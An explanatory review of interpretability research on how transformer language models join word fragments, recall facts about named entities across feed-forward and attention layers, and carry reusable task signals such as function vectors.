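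So language models can respond in steps, and scaling one output was a poor way to look for them. But these experiments cover many attention and feed-forward layers together. In Janiak and colleagues' tests, hundreds or thousands of neuron gates changed sign while the output crossed a single boundary, so a step in the whole model's output needn't come from one entry in one layer.

Even a clear result for a single feed-forward layer wouldn't decide between a list and a rule, because entries with overlapping keys can blend smoothly into one another and a rule can have a sharp boundary, such as one between singular and plural subjects. The experiment would also need new combinations of fragments, made by pairing each of many first fragments with each of many last ones. Researchers could derive a rule for the layer's output from some of the combinations and test it on the rest. If the rule correctly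 predicted the output for real words left out of the derivation, the layer would be using a shared operation. If the output for each real word differed from the prediction in its own way, while the output for meaningless combinations of the same fragments did not, that would point to separate entries.

An experiment by Kaplan and colleagues gives some support to the view that the model stores entries for specific words. They shuffled the fragments of 10,000 words to make nonwords, keeping first fragments first and last fragments last. At layer 13 of Llama 2-7B, a simple classifier could tell words from nonwords with 89% accuracy using the vector at the last fragment, but with only 61% accuracy using the vector at the fragment before it. The real words it rejected were often rare, such as "Unitarianism", and the nonwords it accepted often resembled real words, such as "nonwith". The model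 evidently treats familiar combinations differently from unfamiliar ones. But the classifier needs only a general sign of familiarity, which many words could share, and it used the whole residual stream long after layer 1.

### A general job with particular results

Joining word fragments fits the definition of a processing stage about as well as anything researchers have found in language models. In Llama 2-7B, the same few layers join fragments for thousands of unrelated words. The other eleven models show the same pattern, though the depth of these layers varies by model. Text made only of one-token words doesn't need this step, but split words are common enough that most passages of reasonable length do.

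However, the feed-forward layer's output depends on the particular fragments. Patching the output from "folder" into "food" moves the result towards "folder", so the output isn't a general signal that a word is complete. The links between fragments and meanings are also partly arbitrary, as with "patrolling". A general method of combining fragments could still produce much of the output, especially for words with regular endings such as "eating". The experiments don't yet show how much of the output for a given word comes from such a method and how much is specific to that word.

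## How facts about people and places are recalled

The name "Tim Duncan" does not indicate that he played basketball. A model that gives the right sport for hundreds of athletes must have memorised most of the answers, so facts about named people and places are the strongest case for token-specific associations. The open questions are which components store the facts, whether each fact is stored in one layer or many, and how much of recall consists of general processing steps in addition to the memorised part.

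Even an athlete's name gives some clue to their sport. Google DeepMind's team notes that the last token of the name alone predicts the sport better than an uninformed guess, and that the name's cultural origin may help too. Other facts are much easier to guess. For example, the name "Angela Merkel" is good evidence that she is a native German speaker. CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built to test ROME and that most of the experiments below use, contains both kinds of facts.

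### Three steps from a name to an answer

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J complete prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". They used about 1,200 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly, and proposed three steps:

1. Early feed-forward layers add many attributes of the subject to the vector at the last subject token.
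2. Attention carries the relation, here ownership, to the last token of the prompt.
3. Attention in later layers extracts the requested attribute from the subject's vector and brings it to the last token.

To test the first step, they converted the vector at the last subject token into token scores and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They then counted how many of these appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, ignoring common words. The share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". Some of this overlap was already present in the token embeddings, where the best single token in each name scored 19.3% on average in GPT-2 XL and 28.6% in GPT-J.

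The researchers then set outputs at the last subject token to zero in windows of ten consecutive layers of GPT-2 XL. Removing early feed-forward outputs reduced the share at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while removing attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. This is good evidence that feed-forward layers supply most of the attributes, but weaker evidence that they hold a separate entry for each name. The earliest windows include the first feed-forward layer, which seems to matter for almost every prediction. The measure also counts related words that aren't true of the subject. For Sukarno, the first president of Indonesia, the top tokens included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Some of what the layers add may therefore be general information about a region.

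To study the other two steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to other parts of the prompt, several layers at a time. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the rest of the prompt in earlier layers reduced it by 35–45%. This suggests that the relation reaches the last token before the subject's attributes do.

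In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, the attention output at the last token ranked the model's eventual answer first in at least one layer, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward outputs. When attention extracted the answer this way, it did more than copy the most prominent attribute in the subject's vector, where the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average. Extraction also depended on the first step. Giving the attention layers a subject vector from an early layer made them extract the answer up to 50% less often.

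Like feed-forward layers, attention heads probably store some facts. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, the weights of an attention head linked one of the subject's tokens directly to the answer. These links were spread over 150 heads in GPT-2 XL, and some heads held hundreds of them. The method is approximate because it applies a head's weights to plain token embeddings, whereas in the running model the head receives vectors that earlier layers have changed.

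The relative importance of feed-forward and attention layers also seems to differ between models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated restoration and removal experiments on 17 models, with 100 facts for each. In most GPT and Llama models, early feed-forward layers had the largest effects at the last subject token. In Qwen models, early attention layers also had large effects, and removing them made the model produce far fewer words related to the subject.

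Choe and colleagues conclude that Qwen models store a substantial part of their facts in early attention layers, but another of their tests fits poorly with that. Freezing the most influential attention layers at their corrupted values reduced the restoration effect in Qwen2.5-1.5B by only 8%, compared with 84% for the most influential feed-forward layers. Choe and colleagues argue that information can get around a frozen attention layer by other routes. Alternatively, early attention may combine the parts of a name, and feed-forward layers may then retrieve the facts. Removing attention would then do great harm even if it stored no facts.

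### Isolating the layers that look up an athlete's sport

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) separated the two kinds of layer much more cleanly in *Fact Finding*, a Google DeepMind series on factual recall. They studied how Pythia 2.8B recalls the sports of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. In each prompt, they gave one example about golf and then asked for the athlete's sport. They kept only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

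Google DeepMind's researchers then replaced parts of the model with simpler ones, checking each time how often the result still gave the right sport.

| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything | 100% (by selection) |
| At the end of the name, a linear read-out replaces everything from layer 16 on | 98% |
| Also no text before the name, and no name-specific attention output from layer 2 on | Up to 94% |
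| The same, with the read-out after layer 6 | 85% |

The linear read-out came from the weights of a single attention head in layer 16, which normally moves the sport from the name to the end of the prompt. Deleting the text before the name caused only a small loss, which shows that the model retrieves the sport whenever it reads the name, whether or not the prompt has mentioned sport.

For athletes with two-token names, the researchers also simplified the beginning of the model. The first two layers turn each name into the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. Feed-forward layers 2 to 6, which have about 50,000 neurons in total, transform this sum, and the read-out gives the sport. This reduced model was right for 86% of the names. Because no later attention layer adds anything specific to the name, the experiment isolates the feed-forward layers far better than restoring their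 outputs in a full model does.

The feed-forward layers have real work to do here, because no linear read-out of the original sum could get all the names right. A linear read-out gives each token its own basketball score and adds the two, so

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real players score above some threshold, at least one of the recombined names must also score above it. To recognise the players without also accepting a name like "Michael Duncan", the layers have to respond to the combination of the two tokens.

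In place of the attention head's weights, the researchers also tried classifiers trained on the residual stream for 80% of the names and tested on the other 20%. These also reached good accuracy by layer 6. Success on held-out names usually points to a shared operation, and the read-out is one, since a single linear map works for all athletes. The lookup differs because the language model had presumably encountered the held-out names in training, and its feed-forward layers had already processed them before the classifiers were applied. The test therefore shows that the layers represent basketball players in a similar way, but it doesn't show that they use a rule to determine who plays basketball.

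### How the lookup does not work

The team next tried to explain how the five layers find the sport, and tested two hypotheses. In the simpler one, individual neurons recognise names in a single step. A neuron that computes

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

has an activation of 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 if either part is missing. There are too many names for each to have its own neuron, so each neuron would recognise several and add everything the model has learned about them. As Google DeepMind's researchers report, three of this hypothesis's predictions failed.

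Among the five layers, later ones depend on what earlier ones compute. When the researchers replaced what one layer passed to another with an average and left the rest of the model unchanged, performance fell markedly, especially when they replaced the output of layer 2. This is evidence against the idea that every neuron works directly from the tokens, because the layers should then work in parallel.

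The same neurons should also matter for every fact about a person. The researchers found nine facts about Michael Jordan that the model could recall, and measured how much each neuron mattered for each fact. The neurons' effects on different facts were almost uncorrelated. The only exception was a moderate correlation between their effects on the year he entered the NBA draft and on the year of one of his Olympic appearances, perhaps because both answers are years.

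Finally, the neurons that influence the read-out should themselves combine the two names. To measure this, the researchers calculated

excess = A(Michael Jordan) − A(Michael + other surname) − A(other first name + Jordan) + A(other first name + other surname)

where A is the average activation. The excess is 0 for a neuron that merely adds up evidence from the two tokens, and 1 for the neuron in the formula above. In the neurons that influenced the read-out directly, a median of only about 23% of the excess arose in the neuron itself. Earlier layers had already produced the rest.

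According to the second hypothesis, the first few layers scramble each name into a vector nearly unrelated to any other name's, so that "Michael Jordan" and "Michael Smith" no longer resemble each other. Later layers link these vectors to sports. In its strict form, the hypothesis predicts that classifiers could not identify the sport from the early layers, because the scrambling does not depend on what the name refers to. But the classifiers' accuracy improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a noticeable jump between layers 4 and 5. The strict form also predicts that early layers process familiar and unfamiliar names alike, but their outputs were larger for familiar ones.

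The prediction that layers would break the additive structure of their input did hold. If a layer kept that structure, its outputs would obey the same equation as the scores above. The outputs of most of the five layers went 60–70% of the way to breaking that equation completely. The team considers a weaker version of the hypothesis plausible but very hard to refute.

The most interpretable neuron they found was in layer 5. It was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of what it does is amplify a baseball signal that earlier layers produced, but it also responds to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

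These failures concern how the layers organise what they have memorised, and don't suggest that the layers derive sports from a rule. The baseball neuron responds to many players, but nothing about their names explains why it responds to those players in particular. The larger outputs for familiar names also fit memorisation, since a rule for combining any first name with any surname would not obviously produce larger outputs for familiar pairs.

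We would also expect an efficient store to share neurons between facts. According to *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), several studies have found that the number of facts a trained model stores grows with its size as fast as theory allows. A model that stores facts this densely can't dedicate a neuron to each name.

The team views early feed-forward layers as a *multi-token embedding*, which maps a name of several tokens to a vector, as the ordinary embedding table does for a single token. Later layers can then extract attributes such as sport with linear projections. Researchers can study the structure of the resulting vectors, but the simplest description of how the layers map names to vectors may be the list of names and vectors itself. The detailed evidence comes from one model and covers only one kind of fact, which has three possible answers.

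### General information at the end of the prompt

While the feed-forward layers at the name supply facts about it, those at the end of the prompt do something quite different. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, examined how Pythia 2.8B puts together its answer at the last token. They measured how much each component directly adds to the score of each possible answer, and split each attention head's contribution by the tokens it came from. They found four kinds of contribution:

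- *Subject heads* raise the scores of attributes of the subject, whatever the question. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one such head still promotes "basketball".
- *Relation heads* raise the scores of many answers of the right type, such as countries, whatever the subject.
- *Mixed heads* do both.
- Feed-forward layers raise the scores of many answers of the right type, without favouring the correct one.

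None of these needs to identify the answer alone. In an invented example, the model has to complete "The Colosseum is in the country of":

| | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added because of the subject | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Added because of the relation | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 2 |

The subject's contribution can't decide between Italy and Rome, and the relation's can't decide between Italy and Spain, but their sum favours Italy.

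When Chughtai and colleagues asked for the sports of different people, the feed-forward layers boosted some sports more than others, but they boosted the same ones for nearly everyone. A word swap would cancel this shared effect. Within a single prompt, feed-forward layers seem to add facts specific to the name at one token and general information about the type of answer at another, so an experiment confined to either token would support only one of the two accounts.

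The dataset was small and handwritten. The method measures only direct contributions at the last token, so the feed-forward layers there may have indirect effects that it misses. Chughtai and colleagues also report preliminary signs that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

### Why tracing does not show where to edit

If a fact had a definite location, researchers might expect editing to work best there. Meng and colleagues chose the layers for ROME on this basis, using average results over many facts. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption one fact at a time. For 652 facts in GPT-J, they compared the effect of restoring feed-forward outputs around a given layer with the success of a ROME edit at that layer. They measured success by how much the edit raised the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest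 possible increase.

The correlation between tracing results and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the default for ROME in this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer to edit alone explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised this to 94.8%.

These figures are less dramatic than they look, because ROME's average success was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left tracing little variation to explain. The 94.7% may largely reflect the difference between the last layer and the others. But this can't account for the whole result. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening them and making the model answer correctly from a noisy prompt, using four editing methods. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. That left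 much more for tracing to explain, but it never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

Their proposed explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." A strong enough edit at one layer can override what several others contribute, even if the edited layer never held the original fact. They found this hypothesis surprising, because rearranging a model's layers arbitrarily does great damage. Lad and colleagues later found that swapping two neighbouring blocks in the middle of a model usually does little harm, which makes the hypothesis less surprising.

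Where an edit is made may still affect how thorough it is. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B by continuing to train only selected parts of each model. For athletes, they selected the feed-forward layers across which a classifier's accuracy at identifying the sport from the athlete's name rose fastest. These edits held up better on multiple-choice versions of the questions than edits guided by causal tracing did.

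They also retrained the edited models on the original answers for half of the edited facts, then checked whether the original answers for the other half came back. When the edits were to the lookup layers, those answers returned more slowly or not at all. This result is more informative than success on the edited prompt, because a fact still stored elsewhere in the model should be easy to recover. It supports the view that these layers, as a group, hold much of what the model has memorised about athletes.

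### Which layers a fact needs

Hase and colleagues' hypothesis implies that a model could obtain the same fact in more than one way. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for such alternatives directly. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 CounterFact prompts for each that the model answered correctly with a single token.

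Their method uses two forms of activation patching on the vectors for the subject's name tokens. The first, *lock*, copies one layer's output into every later layer, so that these vectors stop changing. The researchers looked for the earliest layer at which they could lock the vectors and still get the right answer. Given the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the model continues with something like "The" if the vectors are locked early, and with "German" if they are locked at layer 9.

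The second operation, *isolate*, tests whether a chosen set of layers is enough:

1. The first chosen layer receives the original embeddings of "Angela Merkel".
2. Each later chosen layer receives the output of the previous chosen one, as if the layers between them did not exist.
3. The skipped layers receive vectors from a matching prompt about Bill Gates, so that any information other tokens take from them is about the wrong person.

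The search starts from the embeddings and skips as many layers as possible while the model still answers "German". In the example, jumping to layer 5 fails because the model then answers "English", the answer for Bill Gates. Jumping to layer 4 works, and so does jumping from there to layer 8. The search continues until the name's vectors contain enough information for the model to answer correctly. Hochman and colleagues call the result a minimal path.

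| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer at which the answer becomes available | 4.61 | 7.97 |
| Average path length, counting the embedding as a step | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Average number of layers skipped | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average length of alternative paths | 9.47 | 10.47 |
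| Average layer at which alternative paths end | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The answer usually became available early, which agrees with the work on athletes, although for some prompts it took until layer 15 or 20. A single layer was almost never enough, which is strong evidence against the idea that one layer retrieves each fact. The evidence that paths skip layers is good for Qwen but weak for Llama, where two thirds of paths skipped no layers. On average, a Llama path used about 4.9 of the 5.6 layers up to its end.

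To find alternative paths, the researchers repeated the search without requiring the path to end by the layer that the lock had identified. These paths were longer and deeper and skipped many more layers. For about a third of prompts in each model, combining the early steps of the original path with the later steps of the alternative one also gave the right answer.

Further tests showed that the final vector is often not enough for recall. When the researchers replaced the name's vectors with those for the wrong person after the end of the original path, the model failed on more than 99% of prompts, so it does need the path's result. But when they gave the later layers only that result and used the wrong person's vectors everywhere before it, Llama still failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56.1%. In 50.1% of the original paths in Llama and 63.8% in Qwen, at least one layer also had to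 pass information about the subject directly to later tokens. Recall is therefore less orderly than the three-step account suggests, because information moves from a name to other tokens while the layers are still processing the name.

### How much the paths reveal

The skipped layers contained vectors for a person of the same kind, which might have supplied useful information, such as the fact that the subject is a person. The researchers checked this by giving the skipped layers the latest vector from the path instead. The average length of the original paths hardly changed (5.88 in Llama and 7.92 in Qwen), but the alternative paths ended about three to four layers deeper, so their exact location depends on the method.

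A more serious limit is that Hochman and colleagues patched whole layers, including attention, so their results don't isolate what the feed-forward layers do. A layer can be essential to a path because its attention combines the parts of a name, or because its feed-forward layer retrieves a fact. This matters especially for Qwen models, in which Choe and colleagues found large effects from early attention.

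Some of the early steps may therefore have little to do with facts. Llama 2-7B joins word fragments at about the same depth as these paths. To look for a separate joining step, Hochman and colleagues inserted vectors from each path into a prompt designed to make the model reproduce the full name. They recovered the name from only 12.9% of the original paths in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. The models may retrieve an attribute without first building a complete representation of the name. The technique may also miss representations that the models use, as Kaplan and colleagues' similar test on words may have done.

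The search is also greedy. It takes the longest possible jump at each step and never backtracks, so it can miss other paths, including shorter ones. Hochman and colleagues have therefore probably underestimated the number of alternatives. However, they acknowledge that a model may never use the alternative paths in a normal run. The experiment shows only that later layers can produce the answer when they receive vectors that skipped much of the usual processing. The layers might do this regularly as a backup, or the ability might be an unused remnant of training.

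A path counts as successful if the correct answer ranks first, so a skipped layer could still contribute to the model's confidence in that answer. Some early successes may also come from guessing based on names, such as German for Angela Merkel, which would need less processing than recalling an arbitrary fact.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why tracing doesn't predict the best layer to edit. If a name has to pass through several necessary transformations, an edit can succeed by interfering with any of them, whether or not the fact is stored there. This explanation is plausible for early layers, but it doesn't easily explain why ROME works so well in late ones. In GPT-J, which has 28 layers, edits succeeded at layers 21 and 25, although Llama and Qwen usually need no further processing of the name by that depth. Hase and colleagues' idea that an edit overrides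 existing information explains these late edits better. An experiment could compare the two explanations by checking whether edits work better at layers on a fact's path than at nearby layers off it.

### One location, or one association

Hochman and colleagues call the common view that specific feed-forward layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". Their evidence counts against storage in a single place but not against token-specific associations, since a model could store such an association in several places.

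An invented model shows why. Five layers each add 1 to the score of "basketball" when the name is "Tim Duncan", and the model gives that answer if the total is at least 3. The experiments would then turn out as follows:

- Removing any one layer does no harm, and restoring any one layer to a corrupted run doesn't bring the answer back.
- Any three of the layers are enough, so there are ten different minimal paths.
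- An edit that makes any one layer subtract 5 instead of adding 1 changes the answer, so tracing gives no guidance on where to edit.

Yet the model has only memorised, in each of five layers, that Tim Duncan plays basketball. If the five layers instead added 1 to the score of a plural verb after any plural subject, all three results would be the same, but the model would be using a shared operation. Real layers are more complicated because they build on one another's outputs, but that doesn't affect the argument.

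All four combinations of location and specificity are possible:

| | In one place | Spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Token-specific association** | One neuron that links "Space Needle" to "Seattle" (hypothetical) | Athletes' sports in feed-forward layers 2 to 6 of Pythia 2.8B |
| **Shared operation** | The neuron in Gemma 2B that chooses between singular and plural verbs | The waves with which Gromov's network adds numbers |

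Most experiments on facts compare the columns of this table. Restoration, removal, editing at different layers and the search for minimal paths all test where a model needs information or where that information could be changed. Comparing the rows requires tests across different names.

For athletes' sports, the main evidence for the upper row is that no known rule would give the right answers. A second piece of evidence is that a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which Chughtai and colleagues, following earlier researchers, call the reversal curse. They argue that this is expected if training strengthens only a one-way route, in which early layers enrich the vector for A and attention extracts B from it. Their evidence for this explanation is indirect. But the reversal curse can't be a side effect of an editing method, as ROME's one-way edits could be, because it occurs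 with facts that models learn through ordinary training.

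## Feed-forward updates that work for more than one word

Researchers can test whether a feed-forward layer's output is specific to one name by saving the output from one prompt and using it, unchanged, on other prompts. They don't need to know how the layer produced it. If an output computed for Poland also makes the model produce the capital of China on a prompt about China, it can't be just a stored association for Poland. Such transfers are the most direct evidence that feed-forward layers carry out shared operations, though it isn't entirely clear what the transferred output contributes.

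### From Poland to China

In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 Medium a prompt that named Paris as the capital of France and then asked for the capital of Poland. After each of the model's 24 layers, numbered from 0, they converted the residual stream at the last token into token scores. The top token was "Poland" at layer 18. The feed-forward output of layer 19 changed it to "Warsaw", which remained the top token in later layers. On average, other GPT-2 models, GPT-J and the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM showed the same pattern, in which the word from the question rises first and the answer then replaces it.

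Merullo and colleagues saved one feed-forward output for each of three tasks: naming a country's capital, capitalising a word and putting a verb in the past tense. They then wrote prompts that gave no hint of the task by repeating three random words and a test word, as in "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". The model would normally continue with "China". They replaced each feed-forward output from layer 18 or 19 onward with the saved output for naming capitals and checked whether "Beijing" rose in the model's predictions.

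| Task | Right answer ranked first | No real effect | No real effect on a different kind of word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 21.3% | about 37% | about 20% (US states) |
| Capital letters | 53.5% | about 4% | about 5% (words other than colours) |
| Past tense | 7.8% | about 19% | about 22% (irregular verbs) |

In many other cases the right answer moved up the ranking without reaching first place. The average rank of a country's capital improved from roughly 10th to 3rd, and that of a US state's capital from 17th to 4th. A vector saved from one question about Poland therefore also helped with US states, which a token-specific association for Poland would not do.

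The main comparison was with the unmodified model. This is a weak control, because the intervention does two things at once. It adds the same vector five or six times, and it removes whatever those layers would have added themselves. Replacing the outputs with zeros, or with a vector saved from another task, would have separated the two effects. (Replacing a single layer's output also promoted the right answer, but not to first place.)

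A further test on capital letters had better controls. It used ordinary prompts in which the model had to answer "Brown" after seeing "brown" in the question. Removing the top third of the feed-forward layers reduced accuracy from 41% to 4.5%, and putting the saved vector in their place raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector instead reduced accuracy to zero. At least for this task, both the vector and its direction matter.

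The results only partly transferred to GPT-J, where the method worked well for capitalizing words but only weakly for naming capital cities and forming the past tense. Merullo and colleagues suggest that GPT-J may solve the latter two tasks in a less general way, or that their own interventions were at the wrong layers.

Merullo and colleagues examined six more tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In three of them, the relation isn't one-to-one (an animal's category, a person's nationality and a country's official language), and the word from the question never became prominent before the answer. The other three were one-to-one, and two showed the expected sequence, but noun plurals mostly didn't. They conclude that the mechanism is specific to one-to-one relations. The evidence for this limit is weaker than for the original three tasks, because it comes from watching token scores change across layers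 and not from moving vectors between prompts.

### A function, or a push towards city names?

Merullo and colleagues describe the saved vector as applying a function that returns the capital of whatever country the residual stream represents. But the vector might only make city names more likely, while the link to China comes from the residual stream.

An invented model shows how the second possibility would work. Its residual stream has four numbers, which stand for China, Poland, "country" and "city". A token's score is the product of the residual stream and the token's own vector:

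- "China" = (1, 0, 1, 0) and "Beijing" = (1, 0, 0, 1)
- "Poland" = (0, 1, 1, 0) and "Warsaw" = (0, 1, 0, 1)

Before the intervention, the residual stream is (2, 0, 2, 0), which represents China. The saved update is (0, 0, 0, 3), which points only towards cities.

| | China | Beijing | Poland | Warsaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the residual stream | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| From the saved update | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
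| Total | 4 | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The update raises the scores of "Beijing" and "Warsaw" equally and contains no information about China. The model outputs "Beijing" because the residual stream already gave it a higher score than "Warsaw". If the residual stream represented Poland instead, the same update would produce "Warsaw".

The two interpretations are closer than they sound. A fixed vector that goes straight into the final sum changes each token's score by a fixed amount, whatever country the prompt mentions (leaving aside the final normalisation). It can't look anything up. Any link between China and Beijing must come from the rest of the residual stream, from the way the model represents the two words, or from later layers that respond to the vector. What remains open is how specific the push is, and whether later layers do anything more with it. Several measurements would help:

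- *Other cities in the same country.* A push towards cities in general should raise "Shanghai" about as much as "Beijing". A push towards capitals should favour "Beijing".
- *Every city's score for every country.* In this crossed design, a simple push should raise "Beijing" by the same amount whether the prompt repeats "China", "Poland" or no country at all.
- *A substitute vector.* If a vector built only to raise the scores of city names works equally well, the saved output contributes nothing more.
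- *The layer's normal outputs.* If layer 19 applies one operation to all countries, its outputs for different countries should be nearly the same.

Merullo and colleagues report none of these for capitals. The last omission matters most for the dispute over feed-forward layers, because the experiment shows that the layer's output for Poland also works for China, but not that the layer produces a similar output when the question is about China.

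Some of their results do favour a general push. When the intervention failed, the model sometimes named an unrelated city, such as Vienna for Armenia. Before the intervention, the right capital already ranked about 10th on average out of roughly 50,000 tokens, even though the prompt contained no request for a capital. (The average uses reciprocal ranks, so a minority of capitals ranked near the top could account for much of it.) The past-tense vector also helped with irregular verbs about as much as with regular ones. No general rule turns "go" into "went", so the model must get "went" from somewhere other than a vector saved from another verb.

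On this interpretation, the update is still a shared operation, but the rest of the computation depends on the word.

### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a different kind of reusable vector, which comes from attention. They gave models ten examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, followed by a new word. To find the components that carry the task, they proceeded as follows:

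1. For each attention head, they averaged the output at the last token over many prompts for the same task.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the examples no longer showed what the task was.
3. They put one head's average output into the shuffled prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.
4. They added together the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects across tasks, ten heads in GPT-J. The sum is the function vector for the task.

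They then added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J's average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%, and Llama 2 70B's rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J gave a word's opposite in 52.7% of cases even when the phrase just before its answer was "can be understood as a synonym for".

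Todd and colleagues give three reasons for thinking that function vectors do more than shift one word towards another. One is a short proof about opposites. If adding a vector *v* to "big" gives "small", and adding it to "small" gives "big", then

big + v = small and small + v = big, so 2v = 0

A fixed shift that turned "big" into "small" and "small" into "big" would have to be a vector of zeros, which changes nothing, so no fixed shift can work in both directions. Token scores lead to the same conclusion, because a fixed shift that raises the score of "small" relative to "big" does so for both input words, even when the input is "small" and the score of "big" should rise instead. This argument doesn't apply to the three tasks that Merullo and colleagues studied, because they all run in one direction.

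The second reason is that a function vector works best when added in early and middle layers and has almost no effect in late ones. If it acted only by adding to the final token scores, it would work equally well at any layer, because the residual stream would carry it unchanged to the end. Later layers must therefore respond to it. By contrast, the feed-forward outputs that Merullo and colleagues saved worked late in the model, as an update that adds directly to the token scores would.

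For the third, Todd and colleagues built two substitute vectors that favour the same tokens as the function vector. One matched only the 100 tokens that the function vector favours most, and the other matched the whole vocabulary. This is close to the substitution test missing from the work on GPT-2 Medium.

| Task | Function vector | Top 100 tokens matched | All tokens matched |
|---|---|---|---|
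| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| Opposites | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capital letters | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Past tense | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |

Capital cities are the exception. The tokens that their function vector favours most are "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", and matching its top 100 tokens was enough for an accuracy of 58.1%, though results varied widely between runs. So pushing the model towards a set of city names can help a lot on this task, provided that it has enough layers left to choose among them. Matching the top 100 tokens did very little for opposites or capital letters, so the capital cities task is a poor guide to how models perform other tasks.

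Todd and colleagues searched only attention heads, because attention moves information between tokens. Their results show that some heads carry a reusable task signal, but don't rule out that feed-forward layers carry one too. The results also don't show whether attention or feed-forward layers respond to the vector later on.

### Moving the question but not the answer

Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, showed that the task signal also carries over to a prompt with different text. Each prompt contained a story and a question about it. One might ask for the city, and another for the main character's name in a different story. At the last token, they replaced the second prompt's residual stream vector with the first prompt's vector from the same layer.

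In Pythia 2.8B, this changed nothing before layer 13, and after layer 27 the model gave the first prompt's answer. But around layers 15 and 16, the model answered the first prompt's question about the second prompt's story, as accurately as it answered ordinary questions. Variengien and Winsor call this request-patching. They tested 18 models on tasks that also included translation, code and factual recall. In 98 of 106 combinations of model and task, the answer kept at least 70% of its normal probability. Request-patching even worked when the question came before the story in one prompt and after it in the other.

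Because request-patching replaces the whole residual stream vector, it can't show whether attention or feed-forward layers supplied the question. In a more detailed study of Pythia 2.8B, Variengien and Winsor changed only where the attention heads looked in the story, giving each head the pattern it would have for the new question. The new answer reached an average probability of 0.14, compared with 0.69 after request-patching. The feed-forward layers contributed about 26% less to the answer than they would if the prompt had asked that question, whereas after request-patching they contributed about the normal amount. Late feed-forward layers seem to use the question too, rather than only processing what attention retrieves.

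Late feed-forward layers made the largest direct contributions to the answer, but this doesn't show that they supply the particular word. The measure compares the right answer with answers to other questions about the same story, such as "Christopher" with "Valencia", so a layer that promoted every personal name after a question about a name would also score highly. According to Chughtai and colleagues, feed-forward layers at the end of factual prompts similarly promote many answers of the right type.

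Some attention heads, by contrast, were very specific. One contributed to the answer only when the city in the story was Cusco, and another only when it was Valencia. On average, two different prompts shared only 18% of their most important components, although the method would have allowed an overlap of about 83%. The model as a whole separates the question from the story, but this separation is less clear in its individual components.

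### Attention heads that name the task

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, looked for a task signal that doesn't depend on how the prompt states the task. They converted the outputs of attention heads into token scores and found some heads, which they call lexical task heads, whose top tokens describe the task. For questions about Japan's capital, one such head in layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B favours "cities" rather than "Tokyo". It favours "companies" when the prompt asks who makes a product.

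On average, 73% of the heads for a given task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. The criterion was lenient, since a head needed only one matching word among its top ten tokens in 10% of prompts. The causal test is more convincing. The researchers averaged the heads' outputs over many prompts, which removes most of what is specific to any one country, and inserted the averages into prompts such as "Japan:" that state no task. This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Inserting outputs from a related task, such as naming currencies, did not have the same effect.

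These heads are largely separate from the ones that produce function vectors, so the model has at least two sources of task information. Their output seems both to provide a signal to later layers and to influence the model's output directly. When Yang and colleagues amplified the heads for Python moderately, the model switched from writing JavaScript to writing Python, but with too much amplification it repeated the word "Python".

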